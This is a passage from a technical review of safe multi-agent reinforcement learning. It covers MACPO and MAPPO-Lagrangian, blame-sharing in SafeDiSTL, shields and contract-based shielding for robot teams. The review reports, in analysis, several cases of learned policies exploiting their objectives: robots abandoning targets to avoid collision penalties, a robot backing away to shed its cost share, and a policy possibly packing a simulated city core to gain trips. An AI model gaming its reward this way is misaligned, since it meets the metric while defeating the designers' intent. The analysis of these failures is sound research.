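Even so, the bound as printed is wrong when agents affect one another's costs. Suppose a front leg can step or stamp, and stamping jolts the robot, which gives the rear leg a cost of 1 at the next time step. The rear leg has only one action, so its cost advantage, which compares its own actions, is zero, as are $L_i$ and $\nu_i$. The bound therefore implies that the rear leg's cost cannot rise, whatever the front leg does. But if the front leg stamps 20 per cent of the time instead of 10, the rear leg's expected cost doubles.

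The problem remains even when the rear leg has more choices. A small change in the front leg's policy raises the rear leg's cost roughly in proportion to the change, but the KL divergence shrinks with the square of the change, so the allowance is too low when the change is small enough. The shortfall at each update is small when $\nu_i$ is large, so the agents most at risk are those with little control over their own costs, whose $\nu_i$ is close to zero. Kushwaha and colleagues reprint the bound with the same coefficient. A correct version would use the cost advantage of the *joint* action in both places, and each agent would then have to check its update against its teammates' costs as well as its own.

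### What neural networks change

The practical version of MACPO limits the average divergence over visited states, because Gu and colleagues cannot compute the largest divergence over all states for a neural network. It replaces the reward and the costs with linear approximations and the divergence with a quadratic one, solves this simpler problem, then shortens the step until the new policy passes a check on the sampled data.

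It also replaces the calculated radii with one fixed threshold, 0.0065 in the MuJoCo tasks. At the experiments' discount factor of 0.99, $\nu_i$ is 39,600 times the largest cost advantage, so a single agent's step of 0.0065 would need an allowance of about 257 times that advantage. Even if the largest advantage were only 0.1, the cost could rise by about 26 without contradicting the bound. The tasks' cost limits are between 0.2 and 10, so the theory does not guarantee that steps of this size keep costs within them.

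The fixed threshold matters most when all agents have the same cost, as in the benchmarks. If the HalfCheetah's cost is 4 and the limit is 5, each of its six agents may choose a step that it expects to add 1 to the cost. Together, these steps could add about 6, raising the cost to about 10.

When an agent finds no acceptable update, MACPO ignores the reward for one step and only lowers the cost:

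$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta - \alpha \sqrt{\frac{2\delta}{b^{\top} H^{-1} b}}\; H^{-1} b.$$

Here $\theta$ is the network's parameters, $b$ is the direction in which the agent's cost rises fastest, $H$ describes how quickly the policy changes as the parameters change, and $\delta$ is the threshold. The square root makes the step as long as the trust region permits, and $\alpha$ shortens it if necessary. Gu and colleagues give this recovery step for agents with a single cost. The step lowers the agent's own cost without accounting for its teammates' costs, so a leg that stops bearing weight could push the next leg over its limit.

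### MAPPO-Lagrangian

The second algorithm charges a price instead. MAPPO-Lagrangian gives each agent $h$ its own multiplier $\lambda_h$ and trains it on

$$A_h - \lambda_h A_{c,h},$$

the reward advantage minus the price of its cost advantage. The agents still update in a random order. In place of a trust region, the algorithm cuts off any benefit from making an action more than 20 per cent more or less likely than before. This avoids the matrix $H$, whose size grows with the square of the number of parameters. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* describes the method as faster than MACPO on most of the difficult tasks and easier to implement, but without a hard guarantee of safety.

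Individual limits do not remove the duality gap either. If each belt may run fast at most half the time, the best separate policies earn 3, while policies coordinated by a shared coin flip earn 3.5.

In 2021 Gu and colleagues compared MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian with three algorithms that ignore costs (IPPO, MAPPO and HAPPO), using five random seeds for each, and published the results as curves. Both safe methods started from unsafe policies but soon met the limits, and they brought costs to zero on the main MuJoCo tasks and almost to zero on the peg task. The other three exceeded the limits by a wide margin. MACPO's costs fell more steadily than MAPPO-Lagrangian's, which took only five gradient steps per update, sometimes too few to satisfy the constraint early in training. MAPPO-Lagrangian generally earned more reward than MACPO, and on the ant tasks it also earned more than MAPPO. Neither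 safe method earned more reward than HAPPO on any task.

### What an individual limit does in a team

If the front leg's motor has a temperature limit, the best joint policy shifts some of its load to the other legs. The agents controlling those legs lose nothing by taking it, because all the agents share one reward, which falls if the robot slows down. In the two-farm example, limiting only the first farm left the second free to pump as much as it liked, but agents in a team have no reason to use such freedom. A team's limits can still be incompatible, for instance if the robot can only keep one motor cool by overheating another. In that case no policy satisfies all the limits, even though the agents' interests don't conflict.

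In MACPO, which agent owns a limit affects the learning, because that agent estimates the cost and makes the correction. If the rear leg's stamping causes the front leg's violations, the front leg takes the recovery step, even when a small change to the rear leg would have reduced the team's reward less.

Much of the later literature describes MACPO as a method for one global constraint. Kushwaha and colleagues classify it under "Centralized Training with Global Constraints" and describe it as essentially a single-agent method applied to a joint policy with a global cost, although their statement of the theorem gives each agent separate limits. Patel and Truong (2026) also write in *Co2PO* that MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian enforce "global constraints". *SafeDiSTL* is closer to the original when it describes earlier multi-agent work as "generally assuming well-defined, decoupled cost functions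 for individual agents".

The 2021 paper defines each cost as a function of the state and one agent's action, gives each agent its own limits, and uses a separate network to estimate each agent's costs. The mistake is understandable because the benchmark costs are the same for every agent, but it makes comparisons misleading. When MACPO does poorly under a single team limit, as in *SafeDiSTL*'s tests, it is being tested on a problem it was not designed for.

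### Using only the neighbours

MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian train with information about the whole team, and the number of joint states and actions grows exponentially with the number of agents. In *Scalable Constrained Policy Optimization for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024) let each agent use only information about the agents within $\kappa$ links of it in a network. They keep the sequential updates and prove that the joint policy can still improve and meet the safety constraints. Their practical algorithm, Scal-MAPPO-L, is a local version of MAPPO-Lagrangian.

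Ying, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable Primal-Dual Actor-Critic Method for Safe Multi-Agent RL with General Utilities*, study a similar problem, in which agents maximise the sum of their local objectives and each has its own safety constraints. They measure how strongly one agent's state and action affect another's next state. If this influence decays fast enough with distance, ignoring agents more than $\kappa$ links away produces an error of order $\phi^\kappa$ in the Lagrangian (the objective combined with weighted constraint terms), for some $\phi$ below one. With $\phi = 0.5$, each extra link halves the error.

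Chakraborty, Rege and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Locality in Scalable MARL*, show that the policy itself affects this decay. They study policies with a "temperature" that sets how random the choices are, and find that a higher temperature weakens the dependence on distant agents. Their result covers rewards but not safety limits. It suggests that a team can use smaller neighbourhoods if it acts more randomly, though the added randomness may be dangerous for a robot near a wall.

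The assumption of fading influence seems natural for a drone swarm but is harder to justify for a single rigid body, since one leg can tip over the whole ant at once. Zhang and colleagues reported in their 2024 conference slides that, with $\kappa$ of at least 3, Scal-MAPPO-L comes close to or beats MAPPO-Lagrangian on some Safe Multi-Agent MuJoCo tasks, including the 4x2 Ant. If $\kappa$ counts links between agents, three links are enough to reach every agent in any connected network of four, so a good result on that task is weak evidence about large teams.

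### Warning teammates before a violation

Patel and Truong keep the multiplier and add communication. In their method, Co2PO, each agent learns to predict whether it will incur a cost within the next few steps. If the predicted risk is above a threshold, the agent posts a short message to a shared blackboard, summarizing its state and indicating its intended movement and whether it will give way. The other agents read up to three messages and use them to choose their actions.

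Their tests use one team cost, the average over the agents, with a budget of 25 per run. The method therefore belongs with shared limits, although its rivals are the two algorithms of 2021. These are the averages over four tasks in which jointed robots have to run without exceeding a safe speed:

| Method | Best return within the budget | Cost at the end of training | Highest cost during training |
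|---|---|---|---|
| MACPO | 738 | 6.9 | 79 |
| MAPPO-Lagrangian | 1,593 | 1.5 | 2 |
| Co2PO | 1,709 | 12.3 | 231 |

Co2PO earns about 7 per cent more reward than MAPPO-Lagrangian, but is much less safe during training. It needed between 1.6 and 2.8 million of the 3 million training steps to get under the budget, whereas MAPPO-Lagrangian was under it at the first check, after 16,000 steps. Going over budget hardly matters for a simulated cheetah, but Co2PO's peak cost was more than nine times the budget, which would probably rule the method out for a team that has to learn on real machines. Patel and Truong accept that such peaks may be unacceptable in some real systems.

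MAPPO-Lagrangian's final cost of 1.5 was also less than half of its limit. Its multiplier started at 0.78 and moved in steps fifty times smaller than those of Co2PO's multiplier, which started at 0.1, so some of the difference in return could come from a penalty that stayed too high. However, tests without the blackboard suggest that the blackboard accounts for the difference. Removing it lowers Co2PO's return from 2,054 to 1,907 on a two-agent HalfCheetah and from 1,468 to 1,365 on the four-agent ant, very close to MAPPO-Lagrangian's 1,904 and 1,374. Sending messages at every step instead of warnings gives returns of only 1,915 and 1,284. When the hazard predictor is not trained, the ant's return drops to 566 and its final cost rises to 28, above the limit.

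Patel and Truong also tried three navigation tasks in which ants head for goals in a shared space. In the easiest, every method had zero cost, and HAPPO, which enforces no cost limit, earned the most reward. In the other two, no method got under the budget at any point in training. In the first of these, HAPPO had the lowest final cost, 47 against a budget of 25, while MACPO finished at 76 and Co2PO at 79.

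## Robots carrying one load under a single team limit

Three warehouse robots push a large package towards a delivery point, but an obstacle blocks the direct route. To get past it, one robot has to push the package sideways while the other two keep pushing forward. Hongrui Zheng, Aditya Singh and Rahul Mangharam use this example in *SafeDiSTL* to introduce the problem of a team with one reward and one limit. When the package hits the obstacle, the team's cost goes up, but the cost doesn't show which robot should have pushed differently. If training penalises all three equally, they may all learn to push forward less, leaving the package stuck in front of the obstacle.

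Credit assignment means working out how much each agent contributed to a common result. In principle, blaming every robot equally for a collision would be enough, because a learning algorithm compares the costs that follow a robot's different pushes, and the differences average out to zero if the robot had no influence on the collision. But the averaging takes many episodes, because each collision also depends on what the robot's two teammates were trying at the time. With limited data, collisions that a robot had little to do with also affect its training.

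### From a safety rule to a cost

SafeDiSTL starts with a rule in signal temporal logic, a formal language for requirements on how measured quantities develop over time. For the package, the rule is that it must always stay clear of every obstacle. Each obstacle $j$ has a function $g_j(s)$, which is the distance from the package to the obstacle minus a required clearance of 2 cm. The margin of a whole episode $\tau$ is the worst value that occurs for any obstacle at any time:

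$$\rho(\tau) = \min_t \min_j\, g_j(s_{t+1}).$$

A positive margin means the team kept the rule throughout the episode. If the margin is negative, its size is the episode's cost. The limit applies to the average cost, so a team can stay within the limit and still break the rule in some episodes.

The method adds to this cost only when the worst violation so far grows, and it adds only the increase. This idea comes from *State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization* (2023), which treats a single agent. Suppose the package intrudes on the clearance zone by 0, 0.2, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.8 cm at five successive steps. The method then adds 0, 0.2, 0.6, 0 and 0, which total 0.8, the maximum violation. Summing the violations over all steps, which is more common, would give 2.3.

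The running maximum measures how bad the worst moment was, but not how long it lasted. That seems reasonable for a package near an obstacle, but less so for a traffic jam. After a violation, smaller ones also add nothing to the cost for the rest of the episode. The networks that predict future costs during training therefore receive the worst violation so far as an extra input. The policies do not receive it, which should make it harder for them to learn to allow smaller violations after a large one.

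### Dividing a charge among the robots

To divide each charge, the method measures how strongly each robot's action affects the margin:

$$z_{i,t} = \left\lVert \frac{\partial\,[-\tilde\rho(\tau)]}{\partial a_{i,t}} \right\rVert.$$

This is the size of the change in the margin when robot $i$ pushes slightly differently at step $t$ and all other recorded actions stay the same. The simulator must be differentiable so that the chain rule can carry the effect of one push through all the later positions of the package. The exact minimum usually depends on one obstacle at one moment, while the smoothed margin $\tilde\rho$ also reflects near misses. The smoothed margin is used only for the derivatives, and the cost is computed from the exact margin.

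With $N$ robots and a charge of $\Delta c_t$, robot $i$ receives

$$\tilde c_{i,t} = N\,\Delta c_t\, \frac{z_{i,t}}{\sum_j z_{j,t}}.$$

In the example, the violation grew by 0.6 at the third step. If the three robots have sensitivities of 4, 1 and 1, the split is as follows.

| Robot | Sensitivity | Share | Charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| first | 4 | 2/3 | 3 × 0.6 × 2/3 = 1.2 |
| second | 1 | 1/6 | 3 × 0.6 × 1/6 = 0.3 |
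| third | 1 | 1/6 | 3 × 0.6 × 1/6 = 0.3 |
| team average | | | 0.6 |

With equal shares, each robot would have a penalty of 0.6, as in the ordinary multiplier method. The factor $N$ keeps the average penalty the same, so the shares redistribute the penalty without changing its total.

One round of training has five steps.

1. The team runs its current policies for complete episodes.
2. The algorithm calculates each episode's cost, the steps at which the cost grew, and the sensitivities.
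3. It divides each charge among the robots.
4. It updates the policies. For each robot, it uses the advantage for the common reward minus $\lambda$ times the advantage for that robot's own charges.
5. It adjusts the multiplier $\lambda$ in the usual way, using the average undivided cost.

The team limit has a single multiplier, and the split does not affect how that multiplier changes. Any individual limits have their own multipliers and are not split, so they still apply to a robot even when a teammate was responsible for the package.

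### Where the shares can mislead

The sensitivity measures how much a robot's action affects the cost, but not whether the action raises or lowers it. A robot that pushes the package into the obstacle can therefore receive the same share of the cost as one that pushes equally hard to keep it away. The share only determines how strongly a robot's policy reacts to the result, so the robots still have to learn by trial and error which pushes lower the cost.

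Each robot's share also depends on its influence at the moment the violation grows. If one robot sets the package on a collision course and then loses contact with it, that robot has little influence by the time the package reaches the clearance zone, so most of the charge goes to its teammates. The derivatives include an action's later effects, but the method uses them only to divide charges that arise at the same step as the action.

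The robot with more influence on the margin is not necessarily the one that should change its behaviour. Suppose two robots are pushing a package towards a violation with a cost of 1, and either could prevent it. The team would lose 1 unit of reward if robot A changed its behaviour and 3 units if robot B did, but B has four times as much influence on the margin. With equal shares, each robot avoids a penalty of $\lambda$ by changing, so A changes first, when the multiplier $\lambda$ rises past 1. With shares of 0.2 and 0.8, based on influence, A avoids $0.4\lambda$ and B avoids $1.6\lambda$. B then changes first, when $\lambda$ reaches about 1.9, and the team loses 3 units instead of 1.

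A robot could even reduce its assigned share without making the team safer, by backing away from the package. Its influence then disappears, and its share passes to the other robots. The common reward discourages this because the package moves more slowly when a robot backs away.

Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that the divided costs give a biased estimate of how the policies affect the shared cost. They accept this bias in exchange for a clearer signal, and experiments are needed to determine whether the tradeoff is worthwhile.

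Differentiable dynamics may also be hard to obtain for robots that push, grasp and bump into things. The paper suggests estimating the derivatives by rerunning the simulation with slightly altered actions. For three robots that each choose a push in two dimensions, this would take at least six extra runs for every step at which the cost grew.

### Pushing a package around obstacles

Zheng and colleagues tested the method in three simulated tasks, training each method with six different random seeds. They compared it with MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian, the two constrained algorithms from the work on jointed robots, and with MAPPO, which ignores costs. All methods trained for the same number of simulation steps in each task.

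The comparison with MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian doesn't isolate the effect of SafeDiSTL's blame shares, because those two methods also used the violation at every step as the cost and trained a separate network for each agent, while SafeDiSTL used the running maximum and one network for all agents. The paper's appendix has a better test, a variant that keeps SafeDiSTL's cost and common network but blames all agents equally.

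In the transport task, three robots push a square package past round obstacles. The trained policies are tested on 500 episodes for each number of obstacles. An episode counts as a safe success if the package reaches the goal without ever breaking the clearance rule.

| Obstacles | Method | Reached the goal (%) | Kept the rule (%) | Safe success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | MAPPO | 75.7 | 10.4 | 8.8 |
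| 1 | MACPO | 0.0 | 9.1 | 0.0 |
| 1 | MAPPO-Lagrangian | 33.9 | 33.4 | 7.0 |
| 1 | equal shares | 0.5 | 74.4 | 0.2 |
| 1 | SafeDiSTL | 42.2 | 82.0 | 35.6 |
| 3 | MAPPO | 17.9 | 2.6 | 1.0 |
| 3 | MACPO | 0.0 | 7.5 | 0.0 |
| 3 | MAPPO-Lagrangian | 17.1 | 21.2 | 2.2 |
| 3 | equal shares | 0.0 | 62.2 | 0.0 |
| 3 | SafeDiSTL | 13.1 | 17.4 | 3.5 |

With one obstacle, the results fit the deadlock explanation well. Under equal shares, the package stayed clear in about three quarters of the episodes but almost never arrived. Updating the multiplier with Adam, an optimiser that adapts its step sizes, raised safe success under equal shares to 5.6 per cent, still far below 35.6 per cent. MAPPO-Lagrangian had fewer safe successes than MAPPO, so the arrivals it lost through caution outweighed its gains in safety.

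With two obstacles, SafeDiSTL's safe success rate was 16.2 per cent, compared with 4.5 per cent for MAPPO-Lagrangian. With three, the rates were 3.5 and 2.2 per cent, a difference too small to mean much because the standard deviation across SafeDiSTL's six seeds was 2.3 points. SafeDiSTL also broke the rule more often than MAPPO-Lagrangian in this version. Even with one obstacle, SafeDiSTL broke the rule in 18 per cent of episodes, so the policies are not ready for a real warehouse.

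### Staying in radio contact

In the navigation task, four robots pass through gaps in two barriers to reach a common destination, and they must stay in radio contact throughout. In the shortest set of links that connects all four, no link may ever exceed 3.325 m, which is 5 per cent less than the radio range. To succeed, all four must be inside the destination for the last 20 of 250 steps.

SafeDiSTL had a safe success in 43.9 per cent of episodes, compared with 32.8 per cent for MAPPO-Lagrangian, 4.4 for MACPO and 0.8 for MAPPO. SafeDiSTL kept the robots connected about as often as MAPPO-Lagrangian (54.7 against 56.6 per cent), but its team reached the destination more often (71.9 against 53.0 per cent). It also reached the destination more often than MAPPO's team, which did so in 51.2 per cent of episodes, even though MAPPO is unconstrained. Zheng and colleagues explain that robots that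 stay together in the narrow passages hit fewer obstacles.

With equal shares and the running maximum, the safe success rate was 2.6 per cent, much lower than MAPPO-Lagrangian's, so the running maximum did not help by itself in this task. The paper does not test a variant that splits the ordinary per-step cost according to sensitivity, so it is unclear whether sensitivity-based shares would help as much without the running maximum.

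### Metering traffic into a city core

The traffic task has six outer regions around a city core, and every trip from one region to another crosses the core. An agent in each outer region controls how fast vehicles bound for each destination may enter. The rates at which vehicles can leave the core vary at random. The agents' shared reward is the number of completed trips. Demand is about three times the core's capacity, so some vehicles have to wait.

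The core may hold at most about 8,786 vehicles, which is a generous limit. According to the task's formula, traffic flow peaks at 6.3 vehicles per second with about 3,400 vehicles in the core and falls to 1 per second at the limit.

SafeDiSTL completed 71.4 per cent as many trips as unconstrained MAPPO, compared with 47.6 per cent for MACPO and 42.5 per cent for MAPPO-Lagrangian. All three constrained methods almost eliminated overloading. SafeDiSTL's core spent 0.3 per cent as much time above the limit as MAPPO's.

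But the variant with equal shares did even better, with 78.6 per cent of MAPPO's trips and 0.5 per cent of its time above the limit. How the blame is divided therefore does not explain the improvement over MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian. Equal shares with a per-step cost reached only 38.8 per cent of MAPPO's trips, which suggests that the improvement comes from the running maximum. Perhaps the shares matter less here because the regions don't need different roles. Any region can ease traffic in the core by holding vehicles back, whereas the package only gets around the obstacle if one robot acts differently from the others.

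The percentages may also overstate how much safety reduces performance. The traffic flow formula is a cubic that starts rising again at about 10,000 vehicles and exceeds its earlier peak above about 13,200. If the simulator uses the formula in that range, MAPPO can complete extra trips by packing the core with vehicles, which would not work on real streets.

### Other ways to assign blame

Kushwaha and colleagues suggest adapting an older idea to safety, which is to assign each agent the additional risk it causes. One way to measure this is to compare what happened with what would have happened without the agent. The amounts assigned this way need not add up to the team's cost. If it takes all three robots to push a heavy package into an obstacle, removing any one of them prevents the collision, so each is assigned the full cost. If two robots would have been enough, removing one changes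 nothing, so none is assigned any cost. SafeDiSTL avoids this problem because its shares always add up to one.

Information-sharing constrained policy optimisation, a 2023 method by Okawa and colleagues, applies to a global cost. *SafeDiSTL* describes the agents as updating one after another, as in MACPO, and passing information about their updates to the agents after them. This coordinates the corrections without determining which agent caused the violation.

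For very large groups, Ling, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Constrained multiagent reinforcement learning for large agent population*, showed that the standard multiplier method does poorly because it cannot identify the agents that contribute most to violations. Their method applies when only the number and types of agents matter, as in shipping lanes or road networks. In tests on maritime traffic and vehicle routing, it reduced violations and needed less data than earlier methods. It does not suit three robots around a package, because the effect of a push depends on each robot's exact position.

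*Coordination Graphs for Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives each agent its own multiplier and updates it from that agent's own safety score. Separate multipliers may add nothing over a single one when the only cost available is the team's. Cao, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested them in *Who Bears the Burden?* on three simulated buildings under one limit on electricity demand. The multipliers started equal and were updated from the same cost, so they stayed equal and produced results identical to those of a single multiplier.

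### Shares without duties

A share in SafeDiSTL is a number used only in training. It is never given to the robots, so they cannot accept or refuse it. Because all the robots receive the same reward, a large share does not put a robot at a disadvantage. Some of the methods that Zheng and colleagues review instead divide the work of avoiding collisions among the robots as they move, so each robot has its own part to carry out.

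When each agent has its own reward, the shares also affect which agents give up reward to keep the team within its limit. Cao and colleagues give the example of two delivery robots that meet at a narrow corridor, one of them with an urgent package. It is safe for either robot to wait, but the one that waits loses some reward. Their method, LiRA, uses one multiplier for the shared limit and learns what share of the penalty each agent should bear to maximize the total reward. Unlike SafeDiSTL's shares, these are the same in every state. For games with suitably convex costs and rewards, Cao and colleagues prove that each set of shares selects one constrained Nash equilibrium. Changing the shares can change the agents' rewards, but the total cost stays at the limit.

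In the building task, each building earns a reward for keeping its rooms comfortable. LiRA improved the total reward from −16,870 to −14,510 on average and kept the electricity cost just within the limit. In one run, it gave shares of 0.395 and 0.387 to two buildings that had been cooling too much, and 0.218 to one that was often too warm. The first two became more comfortable by using less electricity, and the third lost very little, so there was hardly any burden to share. The average gain also depends on the settings. When Cao and colleagues changed one setting at a time, three of the six alternatives did worse than equal shares.

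## Robot teams that must never break a safety rule

SafeDiSTL limits the average violation, so an occasional episode can still break a safety rule. But if one collision can wreck two robots, the rule against collisions has to hold at every step, preferably during training too.

The simplest approach is to penalize violations very heavily. Kushwaha and colleagues describe one version, in which any violation sends the system into a failure state it can never leave. But a learning robot usually has to break the rule before it can learn from the penalty. In *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, ElSayed-Aly, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2021) tried increasingly large collision penalties on four small grid maps. Robots that learned independently kept colliding, and on two of the maps they learned to avoid the penalty by giving up on their targets.

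### Blocking unsafe joint actions

ElSayed-Aly and colleagues instead put a safety filter, called a shield, between the robots and their environment. The shield replaces any unsafe joint action with a safe one, changing as few robots' actions as possible. Each robot whose action it changes receives a small penalty, so the robots gradually learn to choose safe actions themselves.

In the paper's example, two robots move along a corridor of six cells. If they are in adjacent cells and one tries to move into the other's cell while the other stays put, the shield makes both stay.

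To build the shield, the designer writes the rule in linear temporal logic (LTL), a formal language for stating what must hold always, at the next step, or until something else happens. The designer also supplies a rough model of the environment, which for the corridor contains only the distance between the robots. An algorithm then treats safety as a game in which the environment determines the situation, the shield picks the joint action, and the shield loses if the team ever breaks the rule. The algorithm finds the set of states from which the shield can keep the rule forever, and the shield never lets the team leave that set. The model can omit anything that doesn't affect safety, but the guarantee depends on the model correctly describing everything that does.

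A central shield covers all the robots at once. Four robots with five actions each have 625 joint actions in every state, and the number of joint states also grows exponentially with the number of robots. ElSayed-Aly and colleagues could not build central shields for more than two robots on their grid maps. Their factored shield instead divides the map into blocks, each with its own shield. A robot can cross a border only if the shields on both sides allow it, and otherwise it stays where it is. Because the crossing may be blocked, the shield on the near side keeps other robots out of the border cell until the first has left.

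Neither the central nor the factored shield allowed any collisions. Without a shield, four robots collided about 207 times in one navigation task and about 14,419 times in another over 20,000 training episodes. In the second task, the unshielded robots also earned more reward than the shielded ones, so they gained from colliding. The central shield shortened the robots' routes on three of the four grid maps, probably because unsafe actions had been disrupting learning. Routes were 4 to 17 per cent longer under the factored shield than under the central one, and the paper suggests that switching between shields can cause delays.

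Each robot on these grid maps has its own target and reward. These do not affect the shield, which is built from only the rule and the model.

### What a robot can check alone

Both kinds of shield must receive the intended actions of several robots and be able to override them. A team without reliable communication needs local shields instead. Each local shield is a mask, a list of the actions one robot may take, computed from that robot's own observations. Because nothing checks the joint action, every combination of the robots' permitted actions must be safe.

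Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli (2026), in *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, show the difficulty with two agents that each choose 0 or 1, where only the joint choice of 1 is unsafe. Picture two robots at a narrow doorway, with some invented rewards:

| First robot | Second robot | Safe? | Team reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| waits | waits | yes | 0 |
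| goes | waits | yes | 4 |
| waits | goes | yes | 1 |
| goes | goes | no | none |

A central shield permits the first three rows. If each robot may only take actions that are safe whatever the other does, both must wait forever, because going is unsafe if the other also goes. The team then earns nothing, although it could safely earn 4.

*Shield Decentralization for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Melcer, Amato and Tripakis, 2022) splits a central shield less drastically. According to Adalat and colleagues, its algorithm starts from one safe joint action and adds actions to each robot's mask as long as every combination remains safe. At the doorway, it would start with both robots waiting and then let one go. The order in which it checks the robots determines which one goes, and that order does not depend on the reward.

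Robots that see the full state don't need a shared coin when a safety rule applies at every step. The two conveyor belts needed one because their best policy under an average limit was random. A rule for every step removes some joint actions from each state and leaves an ordinary unconstrained problem, which has a best policy that isn't random.

### A promise from each robot

The method of Adalat and colleagues adds a contract, which consists of one promise, or local obligation, per robot. If the second robot promises always to wait, the first may go, and the team can earn 4.

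1. The designer writes the team's rule in the part of LTL that covers safety, where a finite stretch of behaviour is always enough to reveal a violation.
2. A search program lists possible promises for each robot, using short formulas about facts relevant to that robot, and combines them into candidate contracts.
3. It rejects every contract whose promises do not together imply the team's rule.
4. It turns each promise into a monitor, a small state machine that follows events and enters a "bad" state when the robot breaks the promise.
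5. It checks whether local masks can keep all the monitors out of their bad states forever. If they can, it certifies the contract.

For the last check, let $x$ be the state of the environment together with the states of all the monitors, and let $W_0$ contain every $x$ in which no promise is broken. The program repeatedly computes

$$W_{k+1} = \{x \in W_k : \text{some } R_1\times\dots\times R_N \text{ leads only to states in } W_k\},$$

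where each $R_i$ is a non-empty set of actions for robot $i$. Each round discards the states in which no choice of masks is safe, and this may make other states unsafe in the next round. When nothing more changes, the program looks at the initial state. If it is still in the set, the contract passes, and the sets $R_i$ become the robots' masks.

The check proves all the robots' guarantees together, one step at a time, because they may depend on one another. The guarantees all hold at the start, and if they have all held so far, every permitted joint action preserves them for another step. If robot A can keep its guarantee only as long as B does, and B only as long as A does, deriving each guarantee from the other would prove nothing, because both could fail at the same moment.

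*Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems* (Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling, 2024) had already used promises between agents, but it put the agents in a fixed order, and each could rely only on promises from agents before it. This order also lets the agents train one after another. Adalat and colleagues instead let agents rely on each other's promises and need no training order.

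One of their test tasks, Pressure Plate, has two robots that hold doors open by standing on plates while a third, the runner, heads for the goal. Until the team reaches the goal, a runner in or beyond a doorway must have a way back. An ordinary local shield has to allow for the holders leaving their plates, so it stops the runner from entering the first doorway. Under the contract, each holder must not leave its plate before the team reaches the goal, and the runner must keep its way back open. The holders can meet their obligations whatever the runner does, so the ordered method would probably work here too.

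### When promises are too strict

A contract usually forbids some safe behaviour. At the doorway, the second robot's promise also rules out the third row of the table, in which it goes and the first robot waits. This doesn't reduce the team's reward as long as the first robot should always go first. But suppose one robot has an urgent load, and it is equally likely to be either robot. The team gets a reward of 4 when that robot goes first and 1 when the other does. With the fixed promise, the team averages 2.5. If both robots instead promise to wait unless they have the urgent load, and each knows whether it does, the team gets 4 every time.

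The contract that permits the most actions is not always the best, though, because fewer options can make it easier for robots to learn to coordinate. Adalat and colleagues therefore choose contracts by reward. During training, a selector runs one certified contract for a block of five or ten episodes and records the team's reward. It tries each contract in turn, then favours those with high recent rewards, usually with a bonus for contracts it has rarely tried. Contracts change only between episodes, and the selection cannot make the team unsafe because every contract is certified. The robots need to agree on the current contract but exchange no messages during an episode.

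Adalat and colleagues prove that this approach can match the best safe policy if at least one certified contract permits that policy. They do not prove that the search will produce such a contract or that the selector will settle on it.

### Six environments

The experiments compared fifteen algorithms: five ordinary ones, three with a cost limit of zero, five with ordinary shields and two with contracts. Each ran three times for a million steps. The table shows how many contracts were considered and certified during the search.

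| Environment | Rule | Considered | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car Platoon | each follower keeps a safe gap | 12,001 | 22 |
| Connector | nobody blocks a route reserved for another agent | 4,097 | 81 |
| Flatland | no train ends up in a deadlock | 4,097 | 337 |
| Level-Based Foraging | no agent tries and fails to lift food | 4,097 | 390 |
| Pressure Plate | the runner keeps a way back | 2 | 1 |
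| RWARE (warehouse) | empty robots make way for robots with requested shelves | 1,369 | 16 |

The masks guarantee that the contract algorithms never break these rules if the model behind the masks is right, so the experiments mainly test how much reward the agents still earn. Adalat and colleagues publish the rewards as curves. In Car Platoon, Flatland and Level-Based Foraging, where ordinary local shields are possible, contracts earned more and came close to a shielded algorithm that controls all agents centrally. In the other three environments, no ordinary local shield can enforce the rule without help from teammates. In the warehouse, for example, whether a robot is still in the way after a step also depends on the robot behind it, and its mask can end up empty.

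Training took no longer with contracts. Contract-IPPO, one of the two contract algorithms, took 0.73 to 1.04 hours per run, compared with 0.77 to 1.06 hours for the same algorithm with an ordinary shield, where one was available. These times exclude the search for contracts, which still uses the joint state of the environment and a monitor for every agent. The search should therefore run into the same growth that limited central shields to two robots. None of the six environments had more than three controlled agents.

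The designers also did some of the coordination work themselves, because the search builds promises from facts they define in advance, such as "this robot makes way properly in the queue". In Pressure Plate, the search had only two contracts to consider. The results are therefore weaker evidence for teams whose designers do not know what the robots should promise each other.

Contracts also require each robot to work out its own mask from what it observes. *Generating Local Shields for Decentralised Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2026) deals with teams whose members see only part of the situation. In its tests, teams using some combinations of local shields often reached their targets without collisions.

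### Learning where the team can stay safe

All these shields need a finite model, which is hard to write for a running robot with eight joints. In *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Convergence to Generalized Nash Equilibrium*, Zeyang Li and Navid Azizan have the agents learn where they can stay safe. Li and Azizan reject limits on averages because these don't guarantee safety at any particular step.

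Their rule has the form $h(x) \ge 0$, where $h$ could be the distance to a wall. Satisfying the rule now may not be enough to keep it later. The feasible region, which control theorists call a controlled invariant set, contains the states from which the team can keep the rule forever. To find it, Li and Azizan give each joint policy a safety value,

$$V_h(x) = \min_t\, \gamma_h^{\,t+1} h(x_t),$$

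where $x_t$ are the states that follow from $x$ under that policy and $\gamma_h$ is a discount factor below one.

Suppose a robot is 2 m from a wall, moves 2 m in the next step and can slow down by 1 m per step. It satisfies the rule now, but it will hit the wall because its distances from the wall will be 2, 0 and −1 m. With $\gamma_h = 0.9$, its safety value is $0.9^3 \times (-1) = -0.73$. If it started 5 m away, it would stop 2 m from the wall.

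The safety value as printed can never be positive, because the discount shrinks later margins towards zero. A state that is safe forever has a value of exactly zero, however wide the margin. The proofs still hold, but a neural network's estimate of the value could easily be slightly negative at a perfectly safe state. Li and Azizan mention that other papers include a term for the current margin, and say that their own method works with those formulas too. Including that term seems better in practice.

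Each agent learns a safety policy, trained only to raise the safety value, and a task policy, trained to increase the reward. Inside the feasible region, the task policy may take any action after which the safety policies could still keep the team safe. Outside it, the task policy copies the safety policy, since pursuing reward makes little sense when a violation will happen anyway.

### Why a team settles for an equilibrium

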